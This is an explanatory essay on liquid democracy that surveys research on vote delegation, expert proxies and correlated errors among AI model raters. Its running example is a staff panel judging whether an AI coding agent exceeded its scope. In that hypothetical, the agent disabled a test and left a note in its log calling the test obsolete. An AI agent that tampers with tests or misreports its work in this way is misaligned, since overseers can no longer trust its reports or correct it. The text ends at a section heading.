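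Butterworth and Booth reply that people delegate on trust, usually in advance. They estimate that in a mature system about 90% of votes would be delegated, and that at least 95% of those would follow standing instructions from people who had never looked at the issue. Someone who has not seen the question has no hunch for a proxy to confirm. The percentages are guesswork, since they extrapolate from German Pirate Party figures that do not separate standing delegations from fresh ones. But the argument is good, and it suggests that the twelve colleagues should name their proxies before they see the log. If Dana has already read and believed the agent's note calling the disabled test obsolete, she may look for a proxy who believes it too.

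They also expect voters to review past decisions and learn which experts deserve trust. This works when later events show who was right. A company that votes on what its AI agents did may never find out, so voters can keep delegating to a confident engineer with poor judgement for years.

Their answer to the awkward networks is less convincing. They say that such structures would be small parts of a much larger network, and that for every structure in which delegating to a worse proxy helps, a mirror image would cancel its effect. They give no evidence that the two are equally common. They also rely on "sensible constraints" on voting power to make Condorcet's theorem apply again, so they defend a restricted system, while Kahng and colleagues asked about an unrestricted one. On NP-hardness, they point out that liquid democracy only has to beat the system it replaces, which they take to be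 representative government. That is a fair point about politics, but the fifteen colleagues would otherwise vote directly.

### Three models in which delegation is safe

A worst case may be very unusual. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) studies typical large groups instead. Its model has no fixed network, so anyone can delegate to anyone. It draws each voter's competence at random from the same continuous distribution, then draws delegations at random with probabilities that may depend on competence. Votes that end up in a cycle count as wrong.

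Both properties now hold with high probability instead of in every case. Do no harm means that the probability of delegation doing worse than direct voting by more than ε can be made as small as desired if the group is large enough. Positive gain is stricter than before, because it requires a distribution of competence for which delegation takes a large group from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right.

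Berinsky and colleagues show that a model does no harm if it meets two conditions with a probability that approaches one. The largest weight must shrink towards zero as a share of the group, and the average competence behind a vote must rise by at least some fixed amount. A standard inequality, which Gilbert and colleagues state for weighted votes, shows why this is enough. If *m* is the weighted average competence minus one half, and *n*ₑ is the effective number of votes from the previous section, the probability of a wrong decision is at most

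exp(−2 × *m*² × *n*ₑ).

If nobody casts more than *C* of the *n* votes, *n*ₑ is at least *n*/*C*. For example, if the average competence is 0.6 and nobody casts more than 20 of 10,000 votes, *n*ₑ is at least 500 and the group is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. In the star, where everyone delegates to the centre, *n*ₑ is 1 however large the group is, so the formula provides almost no guarantee.

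The second condition covers groups whose members are close to guessing. If average competence is well below one half, a large direct vote is almost always wrong, so delegation can do little harm. If average competence is close to one half or above, the fixed rise brings the weighted average clearly above one half. Positive gain requires at least one distribution whose average is below one half before delegation and above it afterwards.

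Under upward delegation, each voter delegates with the same probability *r* and picks at random among everyone more competent than herself. If voters are added one at a time, from most to least competent, each newcomer either votes, which starts a new bloc, or joins an existing bloc with a probability proportional to its size. Because a steady share of newcomers, 1 − *r*, start new blocs, Berinsky and colleagues prove that the largest bloc grows more slowly than the group. Their formula for a bloc's expected size gives the expected share of all votes cast by the most competent voter.

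| Group size | If 50% delegate | If 90% delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 29% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 26% |

Average competence rises because every delegation goes to someone more competent, and with a continuous distribution the typical improvement doesn't fade as the group grows. But the right-hand column shows that votes can become concentrated. At the rate of delegation that Butterworth and Booth expect, the best voter among ten thousand would cast about two-fifths of the votes. The theorem still holds at that rate, but only for enormous groups. At a rate of 100%, one person casts all the votes, as in the star.

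In **confidence-based delegation**, people know something about their own competence and nothing about anyone else's. The less competent a voter is, the more likely she is to delegate, and she picks her proxy at random from the whole group. If a share *r* of the group delegates, each person receives *r* delegations on average, and each of the people delegating to them also receives *r* on average. The expected total is about 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*), so when half the group delegates, the average voter at the end of a chain collects about two votes. Some voters collect more, but the largest weight grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size. Only a vanishing share of the votes is lost in cycles.

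Choosing proxies blindly can raise the average competence behind a vote if less competent people delegate more often. Suppose that half the group has a competence of 0.5 and delegates 80% of the time, while the other half has a competence of 0.7 and delegates 40% of the time. Three-quarters of the people who still vote then belong to the more competent half. Every delegated vote ends up with someone who still votes, so the average competence behind a vote rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

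**General continuous delegation.** In the third model, everyone delegates at the same rate *r*, and people are more likely to choose better voters, though a voter can still pick someone worse than herself. A proxy's attractiveness must rise smoothly with competence and never be zero, which limits how much more attractive the best voter can be than the rest. She might be five times as attractive as the worst, but this ratio doesn't grow with the group. Long chains are also rare, because only about *r*² of the votes travel two steps or more and *r*³ travel three or more. The largest weight again grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size. If the better half of the group in the last example is twice as attractive as the other half, two-thirds of the delegated votes end up with the better half, and the average competence of the people casting delegated votes rises from 0.60 to 0.63.

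Berinsky and colleagues consider this the most realistic of the three, and participants in their laboratory experiments behaved roughly as it predicts. An earlier version of their paper, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), concluded that decentralised delegation is "inherently self-regulatory". The published version says only that it *can* be, which is as much as the theorems support.

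The theorems assume that the question has a correct answer, that voters make mistakes independently, and that nobody delegates or votes strategically. Berinsky and colleagues admit that independence is unrealistic. They can relax the assumption that anyone may choose anyone as a proxy, but only for networks in which connections are random and very well-connected people are rare. This still excludes a star network, in which everyone is connected to one central person.

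### Capping a proxy's votes

Kahng and colleagues offered a remedy along with their impossibility result. With a cap on how many delegations any voter can collect, delegation can do no harm and still have positive gain. In a star of 1,001 people, the centre could take only a few votes and everyone else would have to vote directly, so the group would be right almost every time.

The proof works only if the cap is very low. Berinsky and colleagues report that it must grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the group's size, which is below four for a million voters. A guarantee for every possible network must cover the worst one, so a company that knows its own network could probably use a looser cap. For the fifteen colleagues, a cap of seven votes would be enough, since no engineer could then outvote the other two together.

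But the rule is no longer local. Votes arrive through chains, so Paul cannot tell whether delegating to Ruth would take her over the limit unless he knows who has delegated to him, to her and to everyone in between. A central authority has to see the whole delegation graph and decide which principals to turn away. Those people must then vote themselves or accept a second choice. Gölz and colleagues (2018) proposed a gentler version, in which voters name several acceptable proxies and the authority picks one for each voter to keep the largest weight as small as possible. The authority still has a say in who votes on whose behalf. Berinsky and colleagues object that any of these schemes would mean rethinking how liquid democracy works in practice.

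### Splitting a vote

A principal can also spread her own vote over several people. In *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, Zhang and Grossi let each voter keep part of her vote and divide the rest among proxies in any proportion, as the French Pirate Party's platform Congressus already allows. The group can then exactly match the log-odds weights that make it most accurate, which it can only approximate with whole votes.

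Their example has two voters with a competence of 0.9 and three with 0.6. A direct vote is right 87.7% of the time. The best arrangement of whole votes has one weaker voter delegate to a stronger one and is right 91.8% of the time. If votes can be split, the best arrangement has each weaker voter keep 0.36 of a vote and give 0.32 to each stronger voter. The two stronger voters then decide the outcome when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides it when they disagree. This makes the group right 92.7% of the time. In the group of fifteen, each layperson would keep 0.61 of her vote and give 0.13 to each engineer, which produces the optimal accuracy of 79.4% from the previous section.

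Zhang and Grossi's method finds these fractions quickly, even though the problem is NP-hard when votes can't be split. A second version covers networks in which people can delegate only to those they know, as long as a chain of acquaintances connects every two members. Both versions assume that nobody does worse than chance. They also require a coordinator who knows every voter's competence, and a company that knew this could weight the votes directly instead of using delegation.

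Zhang and Grossi therefore also studied voters who divide their votes without a coordinator, each trying only to make her own vote as accurate as possible. The stable outcomes are never worse for the group than when votes can't be divided, and are sometimes better, but they can be just as bad. For example, if everyone knows that Ruth is the best engineer, each principal who cares only about her own vote will give Ruth all of it. But in their simulations, voters on random networks who sometimes failed to pick the best proxy beat a simple majority under certain conditions. Occasional poor choices may have helped, since they keep votes from piling up on one person.

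### Networks without a centre

Chatterjee, Gilbert and three colleagues ask which networks are safe without any cap in *When is liquid democracy possible?* (2025). According to Gilbert and colleagues, the paper's central point is that delegation changes both the average competence behind the votes and the variation in the weighted result, so a rule has to control both. They study a local rule in which a voter counts the neighbours who are more competent than she is by at least a margin α. If that count reaches a threshold that depends on how many neighbours she has, she delegates to one of these more competent neighbours at random. Otherwise she votes herself.

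Gilbert and colleagues extend the earlier guarantees to several kinds of network, including those where everybody knows everybody, random networks where everyone has the same number of links, and networks that set a maximum or a minimum number of links per person. The guarantees also require conditions on competence, for instance that average competence is close to one half, or that nobody is almost always right or almost always wrong. A star network fits none of these descriptions if the minimum is two or more links, because its centre knows everyone and everyone else knows only the centre.

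A limit on links helps because it caps the number of votes one person can hold when delegation chains are short. Chains must be short because every delegation raises competence by at least α. If competences run from 0.5 to 0.9 and α is 0.1, a vote can travel at most four steps. If no more than three people can delegate directly to any one person, nobody can cast more than 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 votes. Gilbert and colleagues use similar reasoning to bound weights in a more complicated model, where a public report can change proxies' reliability after people have delegated. A cap of 121 votes is harmless among 100,000 voters, but on a panel of fifteen it would allow one person to hold every vote.

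### What a panel of colleagues can rely on

The negative and positive results differ in how the number of proxies changes as the group grows. In the star and its variants, a small, fixed number of people collect a fixed share of the votes, however many others join. In the models of Berinsky and colleagues, a fixed share of the group keeps voting, so a group ten times as large has about ten times as many proxies.

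A company can be in either position. Suppose it enlarges its panel from 15 to 105 people, engineers are right 70% of the time and laypeople 55%, and the laypeople delegate their votes evenly among the engineers.

| Panel | Direct vote | Vote through the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 105 people, 3 of them engineers | about 87% | 78% |
| 105 people, 21 of them engineers | about 95% | 97% |

If the company adds only laypeople to the panel, the three engineers become the centres of a star, and delegation makes the panel less accurate than direct voting would. Delegation keeps its advantage if the company also finds or trains more people who can read a log. If everyone chose the same AI rater as their proxy, that rater would be the only centre, however large the panel.

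Colleagues in one company can plausibly meet the assumption that anyone may choose anyone, as long as they have a list of who can read logs. Without one, most of customer support may know only one engineer, or only Paul, who knows one engineer. Colleagues can also ensure that the question has a correct answer by agreeing beforehand on what "deliberately" requires. They can be less confident that nobody votes strategically, since an engineer who deployed the agent may not want the panel to find against it.

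Independence is the assumption the panel is least likely to meet, because all three engineers read the same log, which includes the agent's own account of what it was doing.

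## Do people delegate wisely when they are tested?

The guarantees for large groups hold only if votes move towards more competent people and nobody collects too many votes. Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments to test whether people delegate this way. A team of economists, most of them at Columbia University, ran two experiments of a different kind and found that people delegate too often for their group's good.

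### Groups whose members know one another

Berinsky and colleagues recruited 168 people in groups of 14 to 50, in places such as classrooms and company workshops, so that the members already knew one another to some degree. Each task had eight yes-or-no questions on one topic, such as the location of famous landmarks or the results of upcoming football matches. Before seeing the questions, participants read a description of the topic and chose either to answer themselves or to name another member to answer for them. At the end, they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could work out how the same people would have decided in a direct vote.

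Participants delegated 47% of the time, with rates ranging from 22% to 80% depending on the topic. Less competent people delegated more often, but the difference was modest. On the researchers' fitted curve, someone with a competence of 0.43, the average in the weakest of four bands, delegates about 60% of the time, compared with about 36% for someone at 0.88, the average in the strongest band. People also tended to choose more competent proxies. This tendency was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.17 (where 1 is a perfect match), but too consistent to be chance.

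Votes mostly stayed spread out. Only about 5% of those who voted directly received five or more delegations, and just four delegation cycles occurred. As a rule of thumb, the number of people who together controlled half the votes was about the square root of the group's size, or seven in a group of fifty. In one case out of 32, however, a single participant received more than half the votes and so decided the group's answers alone.

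Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation was more likely than direct voting to find the truth, but the economists point out that the difference in correct answers was not statistically significant. *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, by Revel, Halpern and colleagues, gives figures for an earlier round of six experiments, in which 101 people each answered 25 questions.

| Group | Members | Correct votes, direct | Correct votes, with delegation | Difference |
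|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 11 | 68.2% | 71.3% | +3.1 points |
| Mixed student class | 12 | 72.6% | 73.0% | +0.4 points |
| Graduate class | 32 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 points |
| Sports team | 14 | 74.0% | 74.8% | +0.8 points |
| Financial association | 17 | 69.4% | 72.9% | +3.5 points |
| Employees, students and faculty | 15 | 67.8% | 70.3% | +2.5 points |

Delegation did better in all six groups, but Revel and colleagues warn that the groups were too small for significant results and that the standard errors, which they don't show, are rather large. The gain was smallest in a class whose members mostly didn't know one another outside class, and largest in an association whose members had worked together for years. That fits the idea that people find better proxies when they know one another, but six groups are too few to establish it.

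A more serious problem is that the table shows the share of correct votes, weighted by delegation, rather than how often the majority was right. This share reflects the better-informed votes that delegation produces but not the loss of independent opinions. By the rough score used earlier to compare voting arrangements, the financial association's rise from 69.4% to 72.9% makes up for that loss only if the effective number of votes stays above about twelve. Participants in this round delegated 28% of the time. If five of the seventeen members delegate, twelve people still vote, but with unequal weights, so the effective number is probably closer to ten. Even the group with the largest gain in the table may therefore have reached slightly worse verdicts.

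The same experiments suggest how people misjudge expertise. Overall, proxies were right about 6 percentage points more often than the people who chose them, but rated their own confidence 0.19 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. On English idioms, the proxies were 17 points more accurate. On film music, they were clearly more confident than the people who chose them but only about one point more accurate, and delegation did rather badly. Revel and colleagues suspect that overconfidence sometimes attracts votes. They are right to be cautious, because they asked about confidence only after people had decided whether to delegate, and that decision may have influenced the answers.

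### Why someone who is right 55% of the time should vote

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the group already knows who its experts are. In one version of the model, three of the fifteen voters are experts, and everyone knows who they are and that each is right 70% of the time. The other twelve have competences between 50% and 70%, with every value equally likely, and each knows her own competence but not that of the other eleven. Anyone who delegates gives her vote to one of the three experts at random. The twelve are right 60% of the time on average, so the direct vote is right 83.2% of the time, as it was for the fifteen colleagues when lay competence was 0.60.

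Suppose Dana is one of the twelve and knows that she is right 55% of the time. Delegating to someone who is right 70% of the time helps less than those figures suggest. Her vote matters only when the other fourteen votes are split seven to seven, and such a tie is more likely when some of the experts are wrong. If everyone else votes directly, a randomly chosen expert is right in only 59% of ties, which is still better than Dana's 55%.

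However, other people who know little will also delegate, which gives the experts extra votes. A tie is then even stronger evidence that the experts disagree or are mistaken. If the least competent 16% of the others delegate, a randomly chosen expert is right in only 53% of ties, so Dana should vote. If the less competent half delegate, the figure falls to about 49%, and even someone who is guessing should keep her vote.

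People therefore do best to delegate only if their competence is below 53.2%, which applies to about two of the twelve. Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) call this rate of delegation "counter-intuitively low" in an earlier version of the same study, *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*. The next table gives the group's accuracy in this model and in a smaller version with five voters and one expert.

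| | 5 voters, 1 expert | 15 voters, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% (22% delegate) | 84.3% (16% delegate) |
| Best use of abstention | 72.4% (40% abstain) | 84.9% (40% abstain) |
| All non-experts delegate | 70.0% | 76.7% |

With fifteen voters, full delegation gives 76.7% here instead of the earlier 78.4% because the votes go to experts at random, which leaves a single expert with a majority about one time in five.

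Mooers and colleagues prove that some stable pattern of delegation always beats universal voting if there are at least two non-experts and their competences range continuously from one half up to the experts' level. When all voters want the same outcome, the best pattern must be stable, because otherwise someone could improve it. Universal voting is not stable, because a person who does little better than guessing can improve the group's chances by delegating. The best pattern must therefore include some delegation. This argument fails for abstention, which in some groups cannot improve on universal voting.

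The proof is compatible with the impossibility result of Kahng and colleagues, because it shows that each group has a good delegation pattern, while they showed that no single local rule is safe for every network. Even when people behave perfectly, delegation adds only about one percentage point in both versions of the model.

### Boxes and dots

Mooers and colleagues tested the model on 300 people, mostly students, who took part by video call. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and gave each participant a hint about the colour, along with the probability that the hint was right. In some rounds non-experts could choose a box or delegate to an expert, and in others they could choose a box or abstain. After each round everyone learned where the prize was and how people had voted.

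Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but abstained about the right amount. Even people whose hints were at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time in groups of five and 27% in groups of fifteen. People with equally good hints abstained only 9% of the time in groups of five and 13% in groups of fifteen.

The effect on accuracy was much harder to measure. Groups that could delegate did worse than groups in which everyone voted in three of four comparisons, and groups that could abstain did as well or slightly better, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is not surprising, since delegation and universal voting produced the same verdict more than 70% of the time. In the model, if the less competent half of the group of twelve delegate, the group is right about 82% of the time instead of 83.2%. Each version of the experiment had only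 120 votes per rule in groups of fifteen, so chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about three points.

The second experiment replaced the hints with a test of eyesight. Each of 550 people recruited online saw 300 moving dots for one second. Between 3% and 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right, while the rest moved at random, and participants had to say which direction those few dots were moving. After some training they did this 120 times, and each time they also decided whether to vote in their group's decision. The researchers counted participants as experts if their accuracy over the latest 40 trials was in the top fifth of their group. Participants earned bonuses for their own correct answers and for their group's. Nobody told them how accurate the experts were. Over all 120 trials, about one in ten participants were right less than half the time.

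Campbell and colleagues report that about half of participants delegated when they could, while between a quarter and a third abstained. Universal voting was the most accurate rule at every group size, and abstention came closer to it than delegation did.

Mooers and colleagues used bootstrapping to get clearer results from both experiments. They simulated each experiment 100,000 times by drawing participants at random from their data, putting them into new groups and calculating the verdicts. They looked only at the votes on which two rules disagreed. The table shows the share of simulations in which universal voting was right more often than the alternative on these votes. If two rules were equally good, the figure would be about 50%.

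| | Boxes: beats delegation | Boxes: beats abstention | Dots: beats delegation | Dots: beats abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 5 | 70% | 44% | 87% | 58% |
| Groups of 15 | 67% | 31% | 97% | 69% |
| Groups of 125 | – | – | 95% | 48% |

The evidence against delegation is fairly strong for the dots but weak for the boxes. Bootstrapping adds no information beyond what the original participants supplied, and the 70% for groups of five averages 85% in one version of the experiment and 55% in the other. The losses are also smaller than the percentages may suggest. In groups of five guessing boxes, the most common result was that universal voting was right in 54% of disagreements and delegation in 46%. Since the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of all votes, delegation lowered the group's accuracy by about two percentage points.

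Campbell and colleagues had warned that the losses from slightly too much delegation "soon become severe". The later version describes these losses as small, which fits the data better.

### Why people delegate so readily

People may delegate too much because they are ashamed to abstain but not to ask an expert for help. If so, we would expect them to abstain too rarely, but in the first experiment they delegated too much and abstained at about the right rate. They may instead distrust the other non-experts. Someone who thinks too many badly informed people are voting has a reason to strengthen the experts by delegating rather than abstain. But participants in the first experiment learned after each round how many others had delegated, and this had almost no effect on what they did next.

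Mooers and colleagues prefer the explanation that people don't see what is lost when votes are concentrated in a few experts. Dana compares her 55% with an expert's 70% and doesn't ask how many others are making the same comparison. Someone thinking about abstaining is more likely to ask who will vote instead. People with good hints often delegated, which fits this explanation, but the researchers present it as a conjecture. No one has yet tested whether participants delegate less after learning why a tie is bad news about the experts.

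### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

Both teams found that people delegate about half the time, and they disagree mainly about whether this is too much. Berinsky and colleagues' theorems are about groups that keep growing, where delegating half the time can be harmless. Mooers and colleagues look for the best delegation rate in a group of a given size, and they find that it is much less than half for five or fifteen people. Both teams can be right, but the analysis by Mooers and colleagues is the relevant one for a panel of fifteen.

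The experiments also differ in ways that could have affected the results.

| | Berinsky and colleagues | Mooers and colleagues | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of proxy | Each principal chose among acquaintances | A random draw among the experts | None |
| Reward for being right | None | Money | None |
| Knowledge of expertise | Personal impressions | Exact figures for the boxes, impressions for the dots | Over-delegation looked similar with and without figures |
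| Competence | Averages of 0.43 to 0.88 in the four bands | 0.5 to 0.7 for the boxes | Calculations only |
| Comparison | Direct voting | Universal voting, abstention and, for the boxes, the theoretical best | None |

Berinsky and colleagues object that experiments with strangers cannot show how people find experts among those they know. This is true, but it doesn't explain why delegation did badly among strangers. The strangers' delegated votes always went to experts, which should have made delegation look better. In the economists' groups of fifteen, however, every delegated vote went to one of the same three people. Acquaintance may help by spreading the votes, since people who know different colleagues will choose different proxies. An experiment could test this by letting some groups choose their own proxies and assigning proxies to others, but neither team has done so.

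The teams have not tested the effect of money either. Without a reward, participants may delegate to avoid eight tedious questions, while a reward gives them a reason to think about the group's accuracy. If so, rewards should have reduced delegation in the economists' experiments, but people there delegated about as much.

Only the effect of knowing exact figures has been even roughly tested. Mooers and colleagues ran the dot experiment partly because they worried that stating "55%" next to "70%" had pushed people into delegating. Without the figures, people still delegated much more often than they abstained, and delegation still made groups less accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments also used different participants and tasks.

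The range of competence probably explains more. If the best people in a group are much better than the rest, the group loses little accuracy by relying on them. Mooers and colleagues consider a group of five with one expert who is right 90% of the time and others who are right between 50% and 70% of the time. They calculate that the best use of delegation raises accuracy from about 79% under universal voting to about 90%, a relative gain of 14%. Abstention does equally well. Berinsky and colleagues' participants varied far more in competence than the people guessing boxes, so they had more to gain from delegating. The same may well be true of engineers reading an agent's log, at least when the log contains something that fools most laypeople.

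In both of the economists' experiments, voting took no more effort than delegating, because participants already had their hint or had already watched the dots. But a colleague voting on an agent's log needs forty minutes to read it first, and if she skips the reading, her vote may add nothing. The advantage of universal voting therefore carries over to the panel only if people read the log.

### Questions with known answers

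Everyone on a panel will rarely be able to identify the experts, although Mooers and colleagues assume they can. But a panel could test its members with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already know. A company might stage some cases by instructing an agent to exceed its limits, and then ask colleagues to judge short extracts from the logs.

In the dot experiment, choosing experts by their accuracy on 40 trials identified people who were better at the task, but only slightly. The experts were right 63% of the time on the easier version, and everyone else 58%. On the harder version, the figures were 59% and 55.5%. One reason for the small gap is that a person who is right 60% of the time in the long run will often score 52% or 68% on 40 trials by chance, so some of the supposed experts were just lucky.

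Participants did not allow for this luck. They estimated their own accuracy well, at 58% on average against an actual 59%, but they believed the experts were right 71% of the time when the actual figure was 63%. On the harder version, they believed the experts were right 70% of the time, when the actual figure was 59%. People's actual accuracy hardly predicted whether they voted, but how accurate they thought they were compared with the experts predicted it strongly. A company that chooses its experts with one set of questions should therefore test them again with a new set and publish only the second score.

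A forty-question test ranks people more reliably when their abilities differ more. If engineers are right 70% of the time and laypeople 55%, a given engineer will outscore a given layperson about nine times in ten. An engineer who is right 75% of the time will outscore one who is right 70% of the time only about seven times in ten. So the company could use the test to find out who can read a log at all, but it should not give Ruth more votes than Marek just because she got two more answers right.

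Publishing the scores would correct inflated beliefs about experts, but it might not stop people from delegating too much. The people guessing boxes knew exactly how reliable the experts were and still delegated at least twice as often as they should have. The company could instead use the scores to advise each person whether to vote, or it could let people abstain but not delegate. Abstention did about as well as universal voting in both experiments.

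## What happens when the proxies make the same mistake?

Two colleagues with the same score on a test with known answers may have missed the same questions or different ones. Each can make up for the other's mistakes in a vote if they missed different questions, but the second vote adds nothing if they missed the same ones. Most of the figures so far assume that voters err independently, and measurements show that this assumption is badly wrong for AI models.

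### How correlation shrinks a group

The correlation *r* between two voters' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. Two engineers who are each wrong on 30% of questions would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent, but on about 13% if *r* were only 0.2.

The effect builds up in a group because every pair of voters contributes to it. If *v* is the variance of a single vote, the share of correct votes among *n* equally weighted voters has a variance of *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, whereas independent voters would give *v*/*n*. The group therefore varies as much as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

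*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2, fifteen voters amount to 15/3.8, or about 3.9 independent judgements, and 101 voters amount to 101/21, or about 4.8. However many more people join, the figure stays below 1/*r*, which is 5. (If some proxies carry more weight than others, the effective number of votes takes the place of *n*.)

In the next table, engineers are right 70% of the time and laypeople 55%, as before. The figures for *r* = 0.2 are approximate, because *r* alone doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong.

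| Who decides | Independent errors | *r* = 0.2 between all voters |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 people | 73.9% | about 63% |
| All 101 people | 86.5% | about 60% |
| The three engineers | 78.4% | about 74% |

The large direct vote loses the most accuracy because it relied on many weak judgements whose errors cancelled out. When errors are correlated, the extra laypeople lower average competence and add almost no independent information. Even three engineers who always made the same mistakes would be right 70% of the time, which is better than either direct vote in the right-hand column.

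If only the engineers' errors are correlated, however, delegation becomes less accurate while the direct vote barely changes. At worst the engineers are right 70% of the time, and a direct vote of all 101 laypeople and engineers would still do much better. The company therefore needs to know whose mistakes coincide. A misleading note in the log could fool most of the laypeople, and a faulty log viewer could mislead all three engineers if they all use it.

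### A report that arrives after people have delegated

Proxies who seemed independent when people chose them can later start making the same mistakes. Gilbert and colleagues study this with a common-signal model. People delegate, a public signal takes one of two values, and then the proxies vote. The signal might be an audit, an announcement or a piece of misinformation. Each voter has one competence for each value of the signal. Given the signal's value, voters err independently, but because the signal affects many of them at once, their errors are correlated overall.

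Suppose the twelve laypeople have divided their votes evenly among the engineers, and the company that sells the coding agent then publishes a report on the incident. The report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. The engineers rely on it, so they are always right if it is accurate and right only 40% of the time if it is misleading. The laypeople ignore it and are right 60% of the time either way. On average the engineers are right 70% of the time, so they look like the better voters.

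| | Accurate report | Misleading report | Average | If the engineers were always 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote | 94.3% | 68.5% | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Vote through the engineers | 100% | 35.2% | 67.6% | 78.4% |

The shared report lowers the accuracy of the direct vote by about two percentage points and that of the delegated vote by about eleven. Training more engineers makes this worse. On a panel of 105 people with 21 such engineers, the delegated vote is right only 59% of the time, compared with about 95% for a direct vote. This is because when each person is right 40% of the time, the majority of a larger group is wrong more often. Anyone who could choose what the report says, such as the seller, could make the three engineers reach the wrong verdict about two times in three.

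Gilbert and colleagues' own example has only one volatile voter, who is also right 100% or 40% of the time, and everyone else is right 60% of the time. All the others delegate to this voter, so the group is right 70% of the time, while a large direct vote would almost certainly be right. This proves that average competence is an unsafe guide, but it is weaker evidence about public signals than it seems. As in the star network, the loss comes from giving one person all the votes, and it would be the same if that person were right 70% of the time regardless of the signal.

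In another of their examples, the best proxies are less accurate on average than the people who delegate to them. A large group votes in one of two equally likely states. Half the voters are steady, each right 60% of the time in both states. The other half are volatile, each right 30% of the time in one state and always right in the other. The volatile voters have the higher average, at 65%, but in their bad state only 45% of all votes are correct, so a direct vote fails about half the time. If each volatile voter delegates to a different steady one, the group is almost always right.

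### Delegating only to someone who is better in every state

Gilbert and colleagues' conservative remedy is to delegate only to someone who is better by a set margin for every value of the signal. No engineer in the table qualifies, so all fifteen people vote, and the group is right 81.4% of the time. For any given value of the signal, this rule sends every delegation to a more competent person, and the remaining errors are independent. Earlier guarantees for networks therefore still apply, provided they hold when voters can choose from only some of the better people they know.

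The drawback of the conservative rule is that people may hardly delegate at all when the ranking of voters by accuracy changes with the signal. Suppose engineers are right 95% of the time with an accurate report and 54% with a misleading one, while laypeople are right 55% of the time with either. Delegating evenly would raise the group's accuracy from 75.7% to 77.6%, but the rule forbids it because the engineers are one percentage point less accurate than laypeople when the report is misleading. Each additional possible signal adds a condition that a proxy must meet.

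A looser rule in the same paper lets voters choose proxies who are much better in one state and only slightly worse in the other. The voter picks at random which state to favour. If the required gains are large enough compared with the tolerated losses, the expected competence of whoever casts the vote rises in both states. The group's accuracy may still fall unless there is also a limit on how many votes each proxy collects.

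Both rules need information that a single test score doesn't provide. Gilbert and colleagues leave it to an outside reputation or certification system to find out who is better in which state. The company could collect some of this information by putting misleading notes into half of its test logs and publishing two scores for each person. The company could also let principals withdraw their votes after the report appears, although the model doesn't allow this. But a layperson would then have to recognise that the report was misleading, and someone who could do that might not need a proxy.

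### Do AI models fail on the same questions?

If the twelve laypeople choose AI raters instead of engineers, researchers can measure *r*, because many models can answer the same thousand questions. Kohli (2026) did this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

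The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models amounted to about 2.2 independent judgements. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise this figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Unanimity was also weak evidence of a correct answer, since the models were wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

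Ambiguous pairs, on which all nine models could disagree with most people without being wrong, probably explain little of the result. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the models still amounted to only 2.7 independent judgements. When they chose the better of two chatbot replies in a test with fixed answers, the figure was 2.0. Kohli puts human panels at between 4.0 and 5.8, but this is a rough estimate from ten imaginary annotators drawn from the pooled labels.

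Two larger studies from 2025 measured a different kind of overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues examined how often two models pick the same answer when both are wrong.

| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

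These percentages can't go into the formula, because the formula depends on whether models fail on the same questions, and on a yes-or-no question any two wrong voters give the same answer. The percentages do suggest that models share particular misconceptions instead of guessing separately when they don't know. But a tempting wrong option could attract models that have little else in common, so comparing them with random guessing may overstate how similar they are.

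Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure takes the agreement observed between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible excess. Independent models score 0. The measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, so it also reflects how confident the models were. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes became. Harder questions accounted for only a little of this. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, even between models from different companies with different designs.

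The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were mostly multiple-choice questions or simple classifications. Newer models might differ more from one another, but the trend with accuracy gives little reason to expect this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models share mistakes, with those that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. Nobody has measured *r* for models that judge whether an agent exceeded its scope, and Kohli warns that it may differ for tasks such as reviewing code.

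### Twelve AI products, but perhaps two proxies

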